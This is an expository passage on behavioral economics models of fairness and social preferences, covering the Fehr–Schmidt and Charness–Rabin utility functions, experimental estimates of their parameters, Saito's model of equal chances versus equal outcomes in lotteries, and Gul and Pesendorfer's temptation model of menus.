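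In N, moving from A to C takes 6 marks from the richer person and 4 from the poorer one. This brings the decision maker's payoff closer to the richer person's and further from the poorer person's, so under the Fehr–Schmidt function the decision maker prefers C whenever 3α is greater than 2β. That condition holds for everyone in the 1999 distribution except the selfish 30 percent, who are indifferent. One student out of 30 chose C. Choosing A would require β to be at least 1.5 times α. Saito's axioms allow this, but Fehr and Schmidt's restriction β ≤ α rules it out unless both are zero.

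Ny is even stronger evidence against the function, because C also pays the decision maker 2 marks more than A. Selfish people should choose C as well, yet 23 of 30 students gave up the 2 marks and chose A. Even someone with no envy would need a β of at least 2/3 to choose A.

In R the decision maker is the richest, and their leads over the other two people add up to 11 marks in A and 15 in C. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, anyone with a positive β would therefore choose A. More than half chose C, which takes 6 marks from one person and gives the poorest person 2. These students may have wanted to narrow the gap between the other two people, a concern that quasi-comonotonic independence excludes. But C in game P also narrows that gap, from 9 marks to 1, and only a third chose it. The decision maker in P is the worst-off and gets 4 marks under every option, so no choice helps the worst-off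 person. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that students cared mostly about the total payoff and the worst-off person. The samples are small, and the 18 to 10 split between A and C in P is not statistically significant.

The games also test linearity. In all ten, B is the exact average of A and C, and nobody who is ahead of the decision maker in one option is behind in another. Independence then implies that B is never the unique favourite, just as a dictator can't strictly prefer to give $4. Yet 59 students (16 percent) chose B. Some of them were probably indifferent, because in seven games the decision maker's own payoff is the same in every option. In the other three, 13 of 90 students chose B. Engelmann and Strobel suggest a quadratic penalty to account for such choices. Linearity still fits choices much better here than in the dictator game.

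### The Charness–Rabin function

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin built the two motives that Engelmann and Strobel found into a utility function in 2002. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, give it in a form equivalent to

U(x) = (1 − λ)x1 + λ[δ min{x1, ..., xn} + (1 − δ)(x1 + ... + xn)].

Here λ is the weight on everyone's welfare, and δ divides that weight between the worst-off person's payoff and the total. Both are between 0 and 1. Someone with a positive λ chooses A in game N, and chooses C in game R if δ is above 2/3. The function fails in game P, where it predicts that anyone who cares about the total chooses A, but a third of the students chose C.

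Charness and Rabin gave students a choice between (400,400) and (400,750), where the first number is the chooser's own payoff. With α = 0.5, the Fehr–Schmidt utilities are 400 and 225, so the person chooses the equal allocation, even though the other person could have 350 more at no cost to the chooser. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the Charness–Rabin utilities are 440 and 475, so the person chooses (400,750). About 69 percent of the students did so, but a selfish person is indifferent and may choose either, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. In another task, half the students chose (375,750) over (400,400), giving up 25 and falling behind so that the other person could have another 350. A selfish person would not do this, and the Fehr–Schmidt function allows it only if α is negative, at −1/15 or below.

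With only two people, the Charness–Rabin function is a Fehr–Schmidt function with negative envy. For example, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5 produce the same ranking as β ≈ 0.18 and α ≈ −0.09. The axiom that separates the two functions is therefore Saito's inequality aversion, which requires (0,0) to be at least as good as (0,1), whereas someone with Charness–Rabin preferences who cares about the total prefers (0,1). With three people, the functions also differ on quasi-comonotonic independence, because a concern for the worst-off makes (6,3,3) better than (6,1,5).

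Like the Fehr–Schmidt function, the Charness–Rabin function predicts that a dictator gives either half or nothing. When a dictator divides $10, the total is fixed and each dollar given, up to $5, raises the lower payoff by a dollar. Under the Charness–Rabin function, the dictator therefore gives half if λ(1 + δ) is above 1 and nothing if it is below. Neither function explains a gift of $4.

Charness and Rabin's social-welfare function also doesn't explain why people pay to hurt others. It never puts a negative weight on another person's payoff, so a responder with these preferences accepts every offer in the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin address such behaviour in a fuller model that includes reactions to other people's intentions, so it does more than rank allocations.

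### Estimates and types

The sign of α therefore determines which function describes a person better, at least with two people. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, collects 289 estimates from 40 articles. The weighted means are 0.47 for α (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and 0.33 for β (0.27 to 0.40). These averages fit the Fehr–Schmidt function, although the difference between α and β is not statistically significant.

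The individual estimates fit less well. About 40 percent of the estimates of α are zero or negative, and β is at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 pairs. The estimates also depend heavily on the kind of experiment. In games where the other person acts too, such as the ultimatum game, the unweighted mean is 0.63 for α and 0.11 for β. In individual choices among allocations, α has a mean of 0.12 and a median of −0.07, and β has a mean of 0.31. Nunnari and Pozzi think that α estimated from games measures reciprocity as well as envy.

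In choices among allocations, the typical published estimate of α is close to zero, but weighted means are higher. Using a slightly different version of the same meta-analysis, Fehr and Charness report weighted means of 0.27 for α and 0.39 for β in dictator experiments, both significantly above zero. Across all experiments, correcting for possible publication bias lowers α to 0.34 and raises β to 0.40, which makes β larger than α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. More recently, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports a mean α of 0.02 and a mean β of 0.26, with β larger than α for 68 percent of the people making the choices. These results provide little evidence about linearity, because only two of the 145 estimates of α in the meta-analysis come from a non-linear version of the function.

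An average near zero could mean that few people feel envy or that envious and generous people cancel out. Kerschbamer designed a test in 2015 that classifies each person by the signs of α and β, using repeated choices between an equal allocation and unequal ones. Altruistic people in this test never value the other person's payoff negatively, whether they are ahead or behind, as in the Charness–Rabin function. Inequality-averse people have a positive α and a positive β. Fehr and Charness collect the results:

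| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples (Austria, Germany, Poland) | 28–50% | 7–12% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Denmark, 885 people | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
| United States, 1,000 people | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| Germany, 2,794 people | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |

The Charness–Rabin function describes more students than the Fehr–Schmidt function does, but the Fehr–Schmidt function describes more people in the broad German and American samples. This difference weakens Engelmann and Strobel's result, since all their subjects were taking an economics course. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt found in 2006 that most economics and business students put the total payoff ahead of equality, while most students of other subjects and junior bank employees put equality first.

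The shares depend on the method as well as the population. Another study of 3,691 Danes used an algorithm to find the groups instead of fixing them in advance. It classified 37 percent as inequality averse and 30 percent as altruistic, reversing the order in the table. The meta-analysis finds no significant difference in average α or β between students and other people, though about three quarters of its studies used only students.

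### Whether the parameters carry over between games

If people care only about allocations, their α and β should be the same in every game. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) first tested this by using the parameter distribution they had fitted to ultimatum games to explain four other kinds of experiment. Shaked (2005) argued in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* that the test was much weaker than it seemed.

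Shaked objects that these data cannot show how a person's α relates to their β, because the same people were not observed as both responder and proposer. Shaked also objects to the value β = 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt assigned to the 40 percent of proposers who offer half, because such an offer shows only that β is at least 1/2.

The choice of 0.6 matters in a market experiment where one proposer makes an offer to five competing responders. According to the theory, the proposer ends up with nearly everything if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer's own β is below 5/6. With 0.6 as the highest β, every proposer is below that threshold. The chance of at least one selfish responder among five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, close to the roughly 80 percent in the experiment. If the 40 percent assigned β = 0.6 instead had β = 0.84, which fits the ultimatum offers equally well, the prediction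 would drop to 50 percent. Shaked concludes that Fehr and Schmidt had in effect used the market data to choose the parameter, and so could not claim to have predicted those data.

Binmore and Shaked (2010) continued the criticism in *Experimental economics*. According to Fehr and Schmidt's reply, the critics accused them of changing the parameters to suit new data, because three later papers on contracts use two types of people instead of four. The critics also objected to the selection of evidence on public good games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common fund. For games where players could punish each other, Fehr and Schmidt had relied on data from groups that stayed together, which contribute more than groups of strangers.

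Fehr and Schmidt reply that they had called the 1999 exercise crude. They used two types in the contract papers because four made the analysis too tedious, and they kept the same two types in all three papers. On punishment, they point out that their theory allows any level of contributions if enough players are willing to enforce cooperation, so lower contributions among strangers don't contradict it. This defence is weak because, in the same reply, they dismiss explanations based on social norms on the grounds that a theory consistent with any outcome explains nothing.

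Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. In a rejoinder with the same title as their critique, Binmore and Shaked replied that nobody had disputed their factual claims. The critics are right that the ultimatum data do not determine the parameters, and Fehr and Schmidt accept this. The two sides disagree about how much a loose fit across several games is worth.

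Blanco and colleagues had by then collected the kind of data that Shaked said was missing. In 2005 they had students at Royal Holloway, University of London, each play four games once, without feedback, and they analysed data from 61 students. They measured α from the lowest offer each student would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. To measure β, they offered a series of choices between (20,0) and an equal allocation (x,x). Someone who is indifferent at x has β = 1 − x/20. This method can distinguish between values of β above 1/2, which all lead to the same gift in an ordinary dictator game.

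The distribution of α closely matched the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. Guilt was stronger than they had assumed, with 56 percent of students at β = 0.5 or more, compared with their 40 percent. Seven students (11 percent) had a β above 0.83, the threshold in Shaked's example. Using 11 percent instead of 40 percent in his calculation gives a prediction of 74 percent, still fairly close to the experiment, so the arbitrary value of 0.6 mattered little in that case. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α and β are perfectly correlated was worse. Blanco and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03, and 23 of the 61 students had an α below their β.

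They then used each student's parameters to predict the other decisions. In the ultimatum game, a proposer with β above 0.5 should offer half whatever they expect the responder to do. The totals match well, since 33 students had such a β and 29 students offered half. But only 18 of the 33 offered half, compared with 11 of the 26 students with a lower β.

The public good game gave the same result. Two players had £10 each, and every pound contributed paid £0.70 to both of them. Contributing a pound costs the player £0.30 and narrows their lead by £1, so the model predicts that nobody with β below 0.3 will contribute. Twenty students had a β below 0.3 and 17 contributed nothing, so the totals again matched closely. But 13 of those 20 contributed, as did 31 of the other 41, and the difference between the two groups is not significant.

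A single decision per game is a noisy measure, which alone would weaken these links. Blanco and colleagues suggest instead that the function captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within one person. For instance, a student may reject a low offer to punish the proposer, but might not mind being behind when nobody is to blame.

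## Lotteries over allocations: equal chances or equal outcomes

When two people want the same indivisible good, such as a concert ticket, any allocation of it is unequal, but a coin toss gives them the same chance of getting it. Whether the person holding the ticket would want to toss a coin for it depends on their preference over lotteries, which a ranking of sure allocations does not determine.

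Equality can then mean equal expected payoffs before the draw (ex ante equality) or equal actual payoffs after it (ex post equality). A coin toss for the ticket is equal ex ante but not ex post, because somebody always ends up without the ticket.

### One prize and a coin

Let the prize be worth 1 to whoever gets it. Person 1 can keep it, (1,0), give it away, (0,1), or toss a fair coin for it, ½(1,0) ⊕ ½(0,1). The sign ⊕ means that only the probabilities are mixed, so the payoffs in each allocation stay the same. The axioms on sure allocations used mixtures that average payoffs. An equal mixture of that kind would turn (1,0) and (0,1) into (½,½), an outcome the coin toss cannot produce.

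The simplest way to apply the Fehr–Schmidt function to a lottery is to take its expected value. For someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6, the toss is then worth −0.3 and keeping the prize is worth 0.4, so they keep it. The same is true for any parameters with β below 1. If person 1 wins with probability λ, their expected utility is λ(1 − β) − (1 − λ)α, which rises with λ. Both outcomes are equally unequal, person 1 prefers being ahead to being behind, and the calculation has no term for the fairness of the chances.

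Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967, before the Fehr–Schmidt function, as an objection to John Harsanyi's axioms for an impartial planner. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) describes his example as a parent or planner who strictly prefers to toss a coin when allocating an indivisible good between two other people. In Mark Machina's 1989 version, retold in *Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2012), a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them.

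The mother violates the independence axiom for probabilities. Giving the treat to the older child is the same as tossing a coin and giving it to the older child whether it lands heads or tails. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat, so under independence, a toss that gives it to the younger child on tails should be exactly as good as giving it to the older child outright.

Diamond's planner and Machina's mother have nothing to gain from their choices. Saito studies people who do, and gives the example of two brothers who love football. One finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He can go secretly and feel guilty, or tell his brother, toss a coin for the ticket and risk feeling envious.

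### Two impossibility results

Fudenberg and Levine ask which properties a preference over lotteries can have together. They consider two people, with just sure allocations and fair coin tosses, so independence only has to hold for 50-50 mixtures.

Under their notion of ex ante fairness, person 1 will make a sacrifice on one side of a coin flip if the other side is bad enough for person 2, even though person 1 would refuse the same sacrifice in a choice between two sure allocations. For instance, person 1 may find (8,5) at least as good as (7,7), but if heads gives (1000,0), person 1 may want tails to give (7,7) and not (8,5). A mirror-image property covers fairness to person 1, who accepts an advantage on tails that they would normally refuse because heads treats them badly. Both properties contradict independence, under which the result on heads cannot affect which allocation person 1 wants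 on tails.

This first result applies to every theory that takes the expected value of a utility function over allocations. Fudenberg and Levine name five examples, including the Fehr–Schmidt and Charness–Rabin functions.

An alternative is to apply the Fehr–Schmidt function to expected payoffs. The toss for the prize then has the utility of (½,½), which is 0.5, and if person 1 has α = 1 and β = 0.6, she prefers it to keeping the prize. Her preferences also satisfy ex ante fairness. As sure allocations, (5,5) gives her a utility of 5 and (4,6) a utility of 2, so she prefers (5,5). But suppose a fair coin gives (20,0) on heads. If tails gives (5,5), the expected allocation is (12.5,2.5), with a utility of 6.5. If tails gives (4,6), the expected allocation is (12,3), with a utility of 6.6, so she now prefers (4,6) on tails.

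A problem with this alternative is that only expected payoffs matter, not actual outcomes. In the toss for one prize, each person's expected payoff is ½. The same is true of a toss in which both people win a prize on heads and neither does on tails, ½(1,1) ⊕ ½(0,0), so person 1 must be indifferent between the two. Many people would surely prefer to win or lose together.

Fudenberg and Levine's second result shows that this is not a quirk of the Fehr–Schmidt function. It involves the following properties:

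- Ex post fairness: in at least one case, person 1 prefers a toss in which both people do well or both do badly to a toss in which one does well when the other does badly.
- Correlation invariance: if person 1 prefers one gamble over their own payoffs to another, with person 2's payoffs on heads and tails held fixed, they still prefer it after person 2's two payoffs swap sides.
- State independence: it makes no difference to person 1 if heads and tails swap places.

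No transitive preference has all of these properties. We write each gamble as the allocation on heads followed by the allocation on tails. Suppose person 1 prefers (0,0), (1,1) to (1,0), (0,1). Person 2 gets 0 on heads and 1 on tails in both gambles, so the gambles differ only in person 1's payoffs. If we swap person 2's payoffs in both gambles, correlation invariance implies that person 1 prefers (0,1), (1,0) to (1,1), (0,0). These are the original gambles in reverse order, with heads and tails swapped. By state independence, person 1 therefore prefers (1,0), (0,1) to (0,0), (1,1), which contradicts the original preference.

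Few people care whether they win on heads or on tails, so anyone who values equal outcomes has to give up correlation invariance. Such a person has no fixed attitude to their own risks, and may accept a gamble when both people win together but refuse the same gamble when one wins only if the other loses.

### Saito's model of both kinds of equality

Fudenberg and Levine point out that a weighted average of the two extensions can satisfy both notions of fairness. Saito gives axioms for this weighted average. If p is a lottery, its value is

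V(p) = δU(E_p(x)) + (1 − δ)E_p(U(x)),

where U is the Fehr–Schmidt function, E_p(x) is the allocation of expected payoffs and E_p(U(x)) is expected utility. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only expected payoffs matter, and at δ = 0 person 1 maximises expected utility. For a sure allocation the two terms are the same, and V reduces to U.

Saito's theorem states that such a V represents a preference over lotteries if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Three of them, rationality, inequality aversion and quasi-comonotonic independence, imply the Fehr–Schmidt function on sure allocations. Rationality now also requires the preference over lotteries to be complete, transitive and continuous. The other two axioms, constant independence and dominance, are new.

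Constant independence is a limited version of independence for probabilities. It requires that the ranking of two lotteries stay the same when each is replaced, with the same probability, by the same equal allocation. If person 1 prefers keeping the prize to tossing for it, they must still prefer it when there is a 50 percent chance that the choice doesn't count and both people get $5. The axiom allows the ranking to change when the added allocation is unequal, such as (0,1), because that could turn a one-sided lottery into a fair one.

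Person 1 likes any allocation exactly as much as some equal allocation, whose payoff Saito calls the equality equivalent. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the equality equivalent is 0.4 for (1,0) and −1 for (0,1). A lottery's score for equal chances is the equality equivalent of its expected allocation, and its score for equal outcomes is the probability-weighted average of the equality equivalents of its possible outcomes. Dominance requires person 1 to like a lottery p at least as much as a lottery q if p scores at least as high on both.

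For α = 1 and β = 0.6 the scores are:

| Lottery | Equal chances | Equal outcomes | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prize, (1,0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss for one prize, ½(1,0) ⊕ ½(0,1) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8δ − 0.3 |
| Both win or neither does, ½(1,1) ⊕ ½(0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep a prize and toss for whether the other person gets one too, ½(1,0) ⊕ ½(1,1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Winning or losing together dominates tossing for one prize, so person 1 must like it at least as much. In Saito's model, person 1 strictly prefers it unless δ = 1. Compared with keeping the prize, tossing for it is better for equal chances but worse for equal outcomes, so dominance does not rank the two and the choice depends on δ.

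### Why the axioms produce a single weight

The interesting part of the proof is why Saito needs only one weight for all lotteries, rather than a weight that changes from lottery to lottery.

1. The axioms on sure allocations provide U. An equal allocation has a utility equal to its payoff, so the equality equivalent of any allocation x is simply U(x).

2. Let a be a lottery's score for equal chances and b its score for equal outcomes. Two lotteries with the same a and b dominate each other, so person 1 is indifferent between them. Only the two scores can matter.

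3. The score a is never below b. Taking expected payoffs first lets leads and shortfalls cancel, which can only reduce the penalties in U.

4. For each lottery there is an equal payoff c that is exactly as good. By dominance c lies between b and a. Let δ be the fraction of the distance from b to a at which c lies, so c = b + δ(a − b).

5. Mixing the lottery with an equal allocation moves a, b and c toward that allocation's payoff in the same proportion, so the fraction δ stays the same. By choosing the mixtures properly, we can give any two lotteries with a > b the same pair of scores. They then have the same c, and therefore had the same δ from the beginning.

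Every lottery is therefore worth δa + (1 − δ)b, which is V. Dominance also makes person 1 neutral toward risks that everybody shares equally. A coin toss between (10,10) and (0,0) and a sure (5,5) both have scores of 5 and 5, so they must be equally good.

Steps 2 to 5 rely only on U being concave and linear in mixtures with equal allocations. The Charness–Rabin function has both properties, so someone who cares about the worst-off person and the total payoff can also have a δ.

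### Measuring δ, and when to toss

An experimenter who already knows α and β needs one more indifference to find δ. Suppose person 1 gets $10 for certain and the other person gets $20 or $0 with equal chances. The expected allocation is (10,10), so the score for equal chances is 10. The score for equal outcomes is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, 10 − 10α and 10 − 10β, which is 10 − 5(α + β), or 2 when α = 1 and β = 0.6. The lottery is therefore worth 10δ + 2(1 − δ) = 2 + 8δ. If person 1 finds it exactly as good as $6 each, δ is 0.5, and if they find it as good as $9 each, δ is 0.875. This method identifies δ for everyone except people with no envy and no guilt, for whom δ makes no difference.

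In the choice about the prize, keeping it is worth 1 − β. The toss is worth ½ − ½(1 − δ)(α + β), where the deduction is the expected cost of unequal outcomes. Person 1 therefore tosses if

(1 − δ)(α + β) ≤ 2β − 1.

For α = 1 and β = 0.6, this requires 0.8δ − 0.3 ≥ 0.4, so δ must be at least 0.875. In the 1999 Fehr–Schmidt distribution, 30 percent of people have these parameters. The 10 percent with α = 4 toss only if δ is at least about 0.96, because losing is much worse for them, and the other 60 percent never toss.

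This last number is also the share of people who keep the whole $10 in the ordinary dictator game. The two match because the left-hand side cannot be negative, so a person with β below ½ never tosses, and β = ½ is also the point at which a dictator starts giving money. Saito's model therefore implies that only people who would give away half the money would share the chances of winning a prize. It also implies that, as with money, they share the chances equally or not at all. Between an even chance and certainty, V is linear in the probability that person 1 wins, so the best choice is at one end.

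An earlier version of the paper, *Social Preferences under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2012), also uses δ to reinterpret evidence that people want to maximise the total payoff. About half of Charness and Rabin's students chose (375,750) over (400,400). But each student chose as if they were the dictator, and chance decided the roles afterwards. Suppose a student with α = 1 and β = 0.6 expects the other one to choose the unequal allocation. If both choose it, each has the same chance of getting 750, and the lottery is worth 262.5 + 300δ. Choosing (400,400) instead is worth 462.5. The student therefore chooses the unequal allocation if δ is at least 2/3, although they strongly prefer the equal one when they are certain to be the dictator. Engelmann and Strobel also drew the decision maker at random, so some of the taste for efficiency in these experiments could be a taste for equal chances. But the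 argument depends on the student's expectations, because someone who expects the other student to choose (400,400) should do the same.

### Borah's alternative

In a 2011 manuscript, Abhinash Borah proposed another way to combine the two concerns. As Saito describes it, the value of a lottery is its expected utility plus an equal-opportunity term that depends only on the other person's chances. Saito objects that this term ignores person 1's own chances. The other person has an even chance of winning both in the toss for one prize and in the last lottery of the table, where person 1 always gets a prize. Borah's term is therefore the same for both lotteries, although only the toss gives the two people equal chances. In Saito's model, the expected allocations are (½,½) for the toss and (1,½) for the last lottery, and person 1 feels guilt about the second.

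Fudenberg and Levine give a different formula for Borah's model, in which the added term combines the other person's chances with the payoff that person 1 actually receives. This formula can distinguish between the two lotteries because person 1 always wins in one and wins only half the time in the other. Saito's objection is therefore decisive only against the formula he states.

### Do people share their chances?

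In a probabilistic dictator game, the dictator divides the chances of winning a prize. Philipp Kircher, Sandra Ludwig and Alvaro Sandroni let 60 subjects choose between one euro for themselves, one euro for the Red Cross, and a toss between the two. Saito reports that 25 percent chose the toss, and in a similar experiment with 92 subjects almost 30 percent did. Under expected utility, only people who are exactly indifferent between the euro and the donation would choose the toss, and it is hard to believe that a quarter of the subjects were indifferent.

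Brock and colleagues had 76 dictators at the University of Maryland each make six decisions about 100 tokens worth $10, one of which determined their pay. One decision was the ordinary dictator game. In another, the tokens were chances in a single lottery for $10, so giving away 30 tokens gave the recipient a 30 percent chance and left the dictator with 70 percent. In this lottery task, 43 percent of the dictators gave away some chances, and the average across all dictators was 18 tokens, compared with 21 in the ordinary game. People who compared only final payoffs and preferred being ahead to being behind would have given nothing. Dictators who gave more money in the ordinary game also gave away more chances, as Saito's model implies.

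Choices in the lottery task fit Saito's model less well. Sixteen percent of the dictators split the chances equally and 57 percent gave nothing. The remaining 27 percent chose something else, which the model does not allow.

Brock and colleagues also conclude that dictators do not compare expected payoffs alone. In two of the tasks, the dictator kept a sure amount and bought the recipient a chance of a prize. Expected payoffs were the same as in the ordinary game, but dictators gave less. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment also titled *Dictating the Risk*, object that the differences between the most relevant tasks are not significant, that the argument assumes risk-neutral subjects, and that the tasks differed in how much they disclosed about the dictator's choice.

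One comparison supports the objection. The prize that dictators bought for the recipient was $10 in one task and $5 in the other. With a $5 prize the recipient could never end up ahead, so a dictator who dislikes falling behind should have given more. But the dictators who gave anything gave less when the prize was $5. Concern for equal outcomes explains this poorly, whatever its weight. The criticism does not undermine the finding that many people share chances, which is enough to reject δ = 0.

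Other evidence points to a concern for outcomes. In an earlier experiment, Krawczyk and Le Lec let dictators share chances either in a single lottery with one winner or in independent lotteries that both people could win. Dictators gave away more in the independent lotteries. Expected payoffs are the same in both kinds of lottery, so someone with δ = 1 should not distinguish between them.

Choices behind a veil of ignorance suggest the same. In experiments by Shachar Kariv and William Zame, which Saito discusses, subjects divided a sum into two payoffs, and a fair draw then determined who received which. Adding one unit to the second payoff reduced the first by q units, with q at least 1, so favoring the first payoff raised the total whenever q exceeded 1. Everyone's chances were equal whatever the division, but the most common choice was close to an equal division, and only about 7 percent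 put everything into one payoff.

In Saito's model, a subject puts everything into one payoff if (1 − δ)(α + β) is at most (q − 1)/(q + 1). The left-hand side measures the subject's dislike of unequal outcomes, and it also determines whether they toss a coin for the prize. For someone with β = 0.6 who tosses, it is at most 0.2, so they should put everything into one payoff whenever q is 1.5 or more. The comparison doesn't refute the model, because the two kinds of experiment had different subjects and the prices varied. Still, it is difficult to explain with one value of δ why a person would both toss a coin for the prize and insist on equal payoffs behind the veil, unless their β is well above 0.6.

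### Risk attitudes and estimates for each person

Both terms of Saito's V are linear in money when payoffs are equal, so the model cannot represent ordinary risk aversion. Cettolin, Riedl and Tran (2016), in *Giving in the Face of Risk*, found that giving varied with risk aversion. Their subjects earned money in pairs, and one member of each pair then divided the total. In one experiment the beneficiary's share was a gamble with an expected value equal to the amount given, and in the other the giver's own share was a gamble. More risk-averse givers gave more when the beneficiary faced the risk and less when they faced it themselves. Cettolin and colleagues found only limited support for the changes in giving that Saito's model predicts.

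Putting a curved utility function inside V introduces risk aversion but creates a new problem, because δ, the weight on equal chances, then affects whether person 1 gambles even when both people always receive the same payoff. Suppose that the utility of an equal allocation is the square root of the payoff, and consider a fair coin toss between (10,10) and (0,0). The expected allocation, (5,5), has a utility of √5, or about 2.24, and the toss has an expected utility of about 1.58. The sure allocation (4,4) has a utility of 2, so person 1 takes the toss if δ is at least about 0.64 and refuses it if δ is lower.

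Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, tested this implication with 158 participants at a university in Lima, who made 178 choices each. Some choices were between gambles that always paid both people the same, which measure attitudes to risk alone. Others were between gambles in which one person's payoff was high when the other's was low. Participants also divided money without risk, and in 28 decisions they divided the chances between an allocation that favoured themselves and one that favoured their partner.

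People who shared chances more often were not more tolerant of risk, contrary to what the curved version of Saito's model implies. But inequality did affect risk-taking. Participants chose the safe option 51 percent more often when luck was opposed than when it was shared, whereas someone who compares only expected payoffs would choose it equally often in both cases. Depending on the criterion, 50 to 70 percent of participants consistently shared chances. Feldman and López Vargas attribute the lower figures in earlier studies to the small number of decisions, since a mostly selfish person shares only when the partner gains a lot from each percentage point.

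Their own model compares the two people's whole payoff distributions instead of their average payoffs. It penalises ex ante inequality by the squared difference between the distributions, so the first few percentage points that person 1 gives away reduce the penalty most. This changes the predictions for the coin. With α = 1 and β = 0.6 again, linear payoffs and no risk aversion, person 1 starts to share chances when the weight on ex ante inequality exceeds 0.44, half of Saito's threshold, and gives the other person a 25 percent chance at a weight of 0.875. Partial sharing, which Saito's model excludes, becomes the normal case.

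Feldman and López Vargas estimated this model for each of the 118 participants whose choices were consistent enough. The median weight on ex ante inequality is 0.21, but a quarter of the participants are below 0.04 and another quarter above 0.76. About a third put more weight on chances than on outcomes. The model predicted choices left out of the estimation better than Saito's original version did, but only slightly better than the curved version, which has the same number of parameters.

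These estimates vary widely across people, so no single δ describes a population. Participants made all their choices in one session, so the estimates do not show whether each person's δ is stable over time. The estimated δ also depends on the model. When α = 1 and β = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 leads to some sharing in one model and none in the other.

### After the draw

Someone who prefers tossing a coin may want to toss it again after it lands. With α = 1, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, the toss is worth 0.42 and keeping the prize is worth 0.4. Person 1 would want another toss after losing, which leaves (0,1), worth −1, but also after winning, which leaves (1,0), worth 0.4. Anyone who reapplies V after each toss would therefore keep tossing and never award the prize. Economists call this the problem of dynamic consistency, and Machina's example comes from an article about it. The mother avoids the problem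 if she treats the first toss as final, but then her ranking of allocations depends on how they came about as well as on who gets what.

The same tension exists for people who divide chances between others. Suppose Ann holds three raffle tickets, Bob holds one, and a spectator has four more to hand out. Giving one to Ann and three to Bob equalises their chances. But if the spectator learns beforehand that the winning ticket is among those four, the tickets Ann and Bob already hold are worthless, and equal chances require giving them two each.

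Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, studied choices of this kind before and after some of the uncertainty was resolved. Subjects most commonly chose the ex ante fair option at first, then switched to the ex post fair option.

One explanation is that these people care about consequences but are inconsistent over time, so that they in effect put less weight on equal chances once the draw has taken place. The other is that they follow a rule, such as dividing equally whatever they have to divide, and apply it to whichever decision they face. The two explanations imply different behavior before the draw. People whose preferences change should make a plan that they later want to abandon, and may want to bind themselves to it, whereas people who follow a rule already plan to switch and have no reason to bind themselves.

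Andreoni and colleagues tested this by asking subjects for their plans and offering them commitment. The most common attitude was a time-consistent preference for simple rules. People with this preference follow the same rule throughout, but their choices look like a high δ before the draw and a low δ after it, so their δ is not a stable taste that an experimenter could measure in one choice and use to predict the next.

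## Ranking menus: the model of shame

Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012), in *Ashamed to be selfish*, think that many people give because the recipient can see them choosing. Saito and his critics disagree about how much equal chances matter, but they all assume that people give because they care who gets what.

*Ashamed to be Selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, gives two everyday examples. One person donates to a charity that phones them but wishes they hadn't been at home to take the call. Another crosses the road to avoid meeting a beggar. Someone who wanted the charity or the beggar to have more money would be glad of the chance to give, and someone who cared only about their own money would take the call and say no. Dictators who pay to leave the game unseen seem to behave like the two people in the examples.

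A ranking of allocations can't describe such people, because the options they turn down affect how they feel about the one they take. The theory therefore has to start from a ranking of menus.

### Temptation as the template

The method comes from *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001). In the paper's main example, someone decides in the morning where to have lunch. They would rather eat a vegetarian dish, x, than a hamburger, y, but know they will crave the hamburger by noon. If they pick a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger out of reach, they prefer {x} to {x,y}. If they expect to give in whenever both are on offer, they are indifferent between {x,y} and {y}. If they expect to resist, they rank {x,y} strictly between {x} and {y}, because they get the dish they wanted but resisting is unpleasant.

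Gul and Pesendorfer put four axioms on a person's preference over menus. The first three require it to be complete and transitive, to be continuous, and to satisfy independence. The options on a menu are lotteries, and a mixture of two menus is the menu of all mixtures of an option from one with an option from the other. The new axiom, set betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A is at least as good as their union A ∪ B, which in turn is at least as good as B. Strategic rationality is the special case in which A ∪ B is always exactly as good as A.

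Set betweenness follows from two assumptions about temptation. An option the person doesn't choose can only hurt, and only the most tempting option on a menu does any harm. Suppose that from A ∪ B the person would choose x, which is in A, while the most tempting option, y, is in B. Choosing x from A alone would be no worse, so A is at least as good as the union. Anything the person would choose from B is also in the union, where y is just as tempting, so the union is at least as good as B.

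The four axioms hold if and only if there are two linear utility functions u and v such that

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

represents the preference, where x and y each range over all the options in A. The function u ranks singletons, so it measures what the person wants when there is nothing left to choose, and v measures temptation. Suppose that u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the dish and 3 for the hamburger. The person maximises u + v, which is 10 for the dish and 7 for the hamburger, so they eat the dish. But the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7, and the 3 is the cost of self-control. If v is 8 for the hamburger instead, the person eats the hamburger and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

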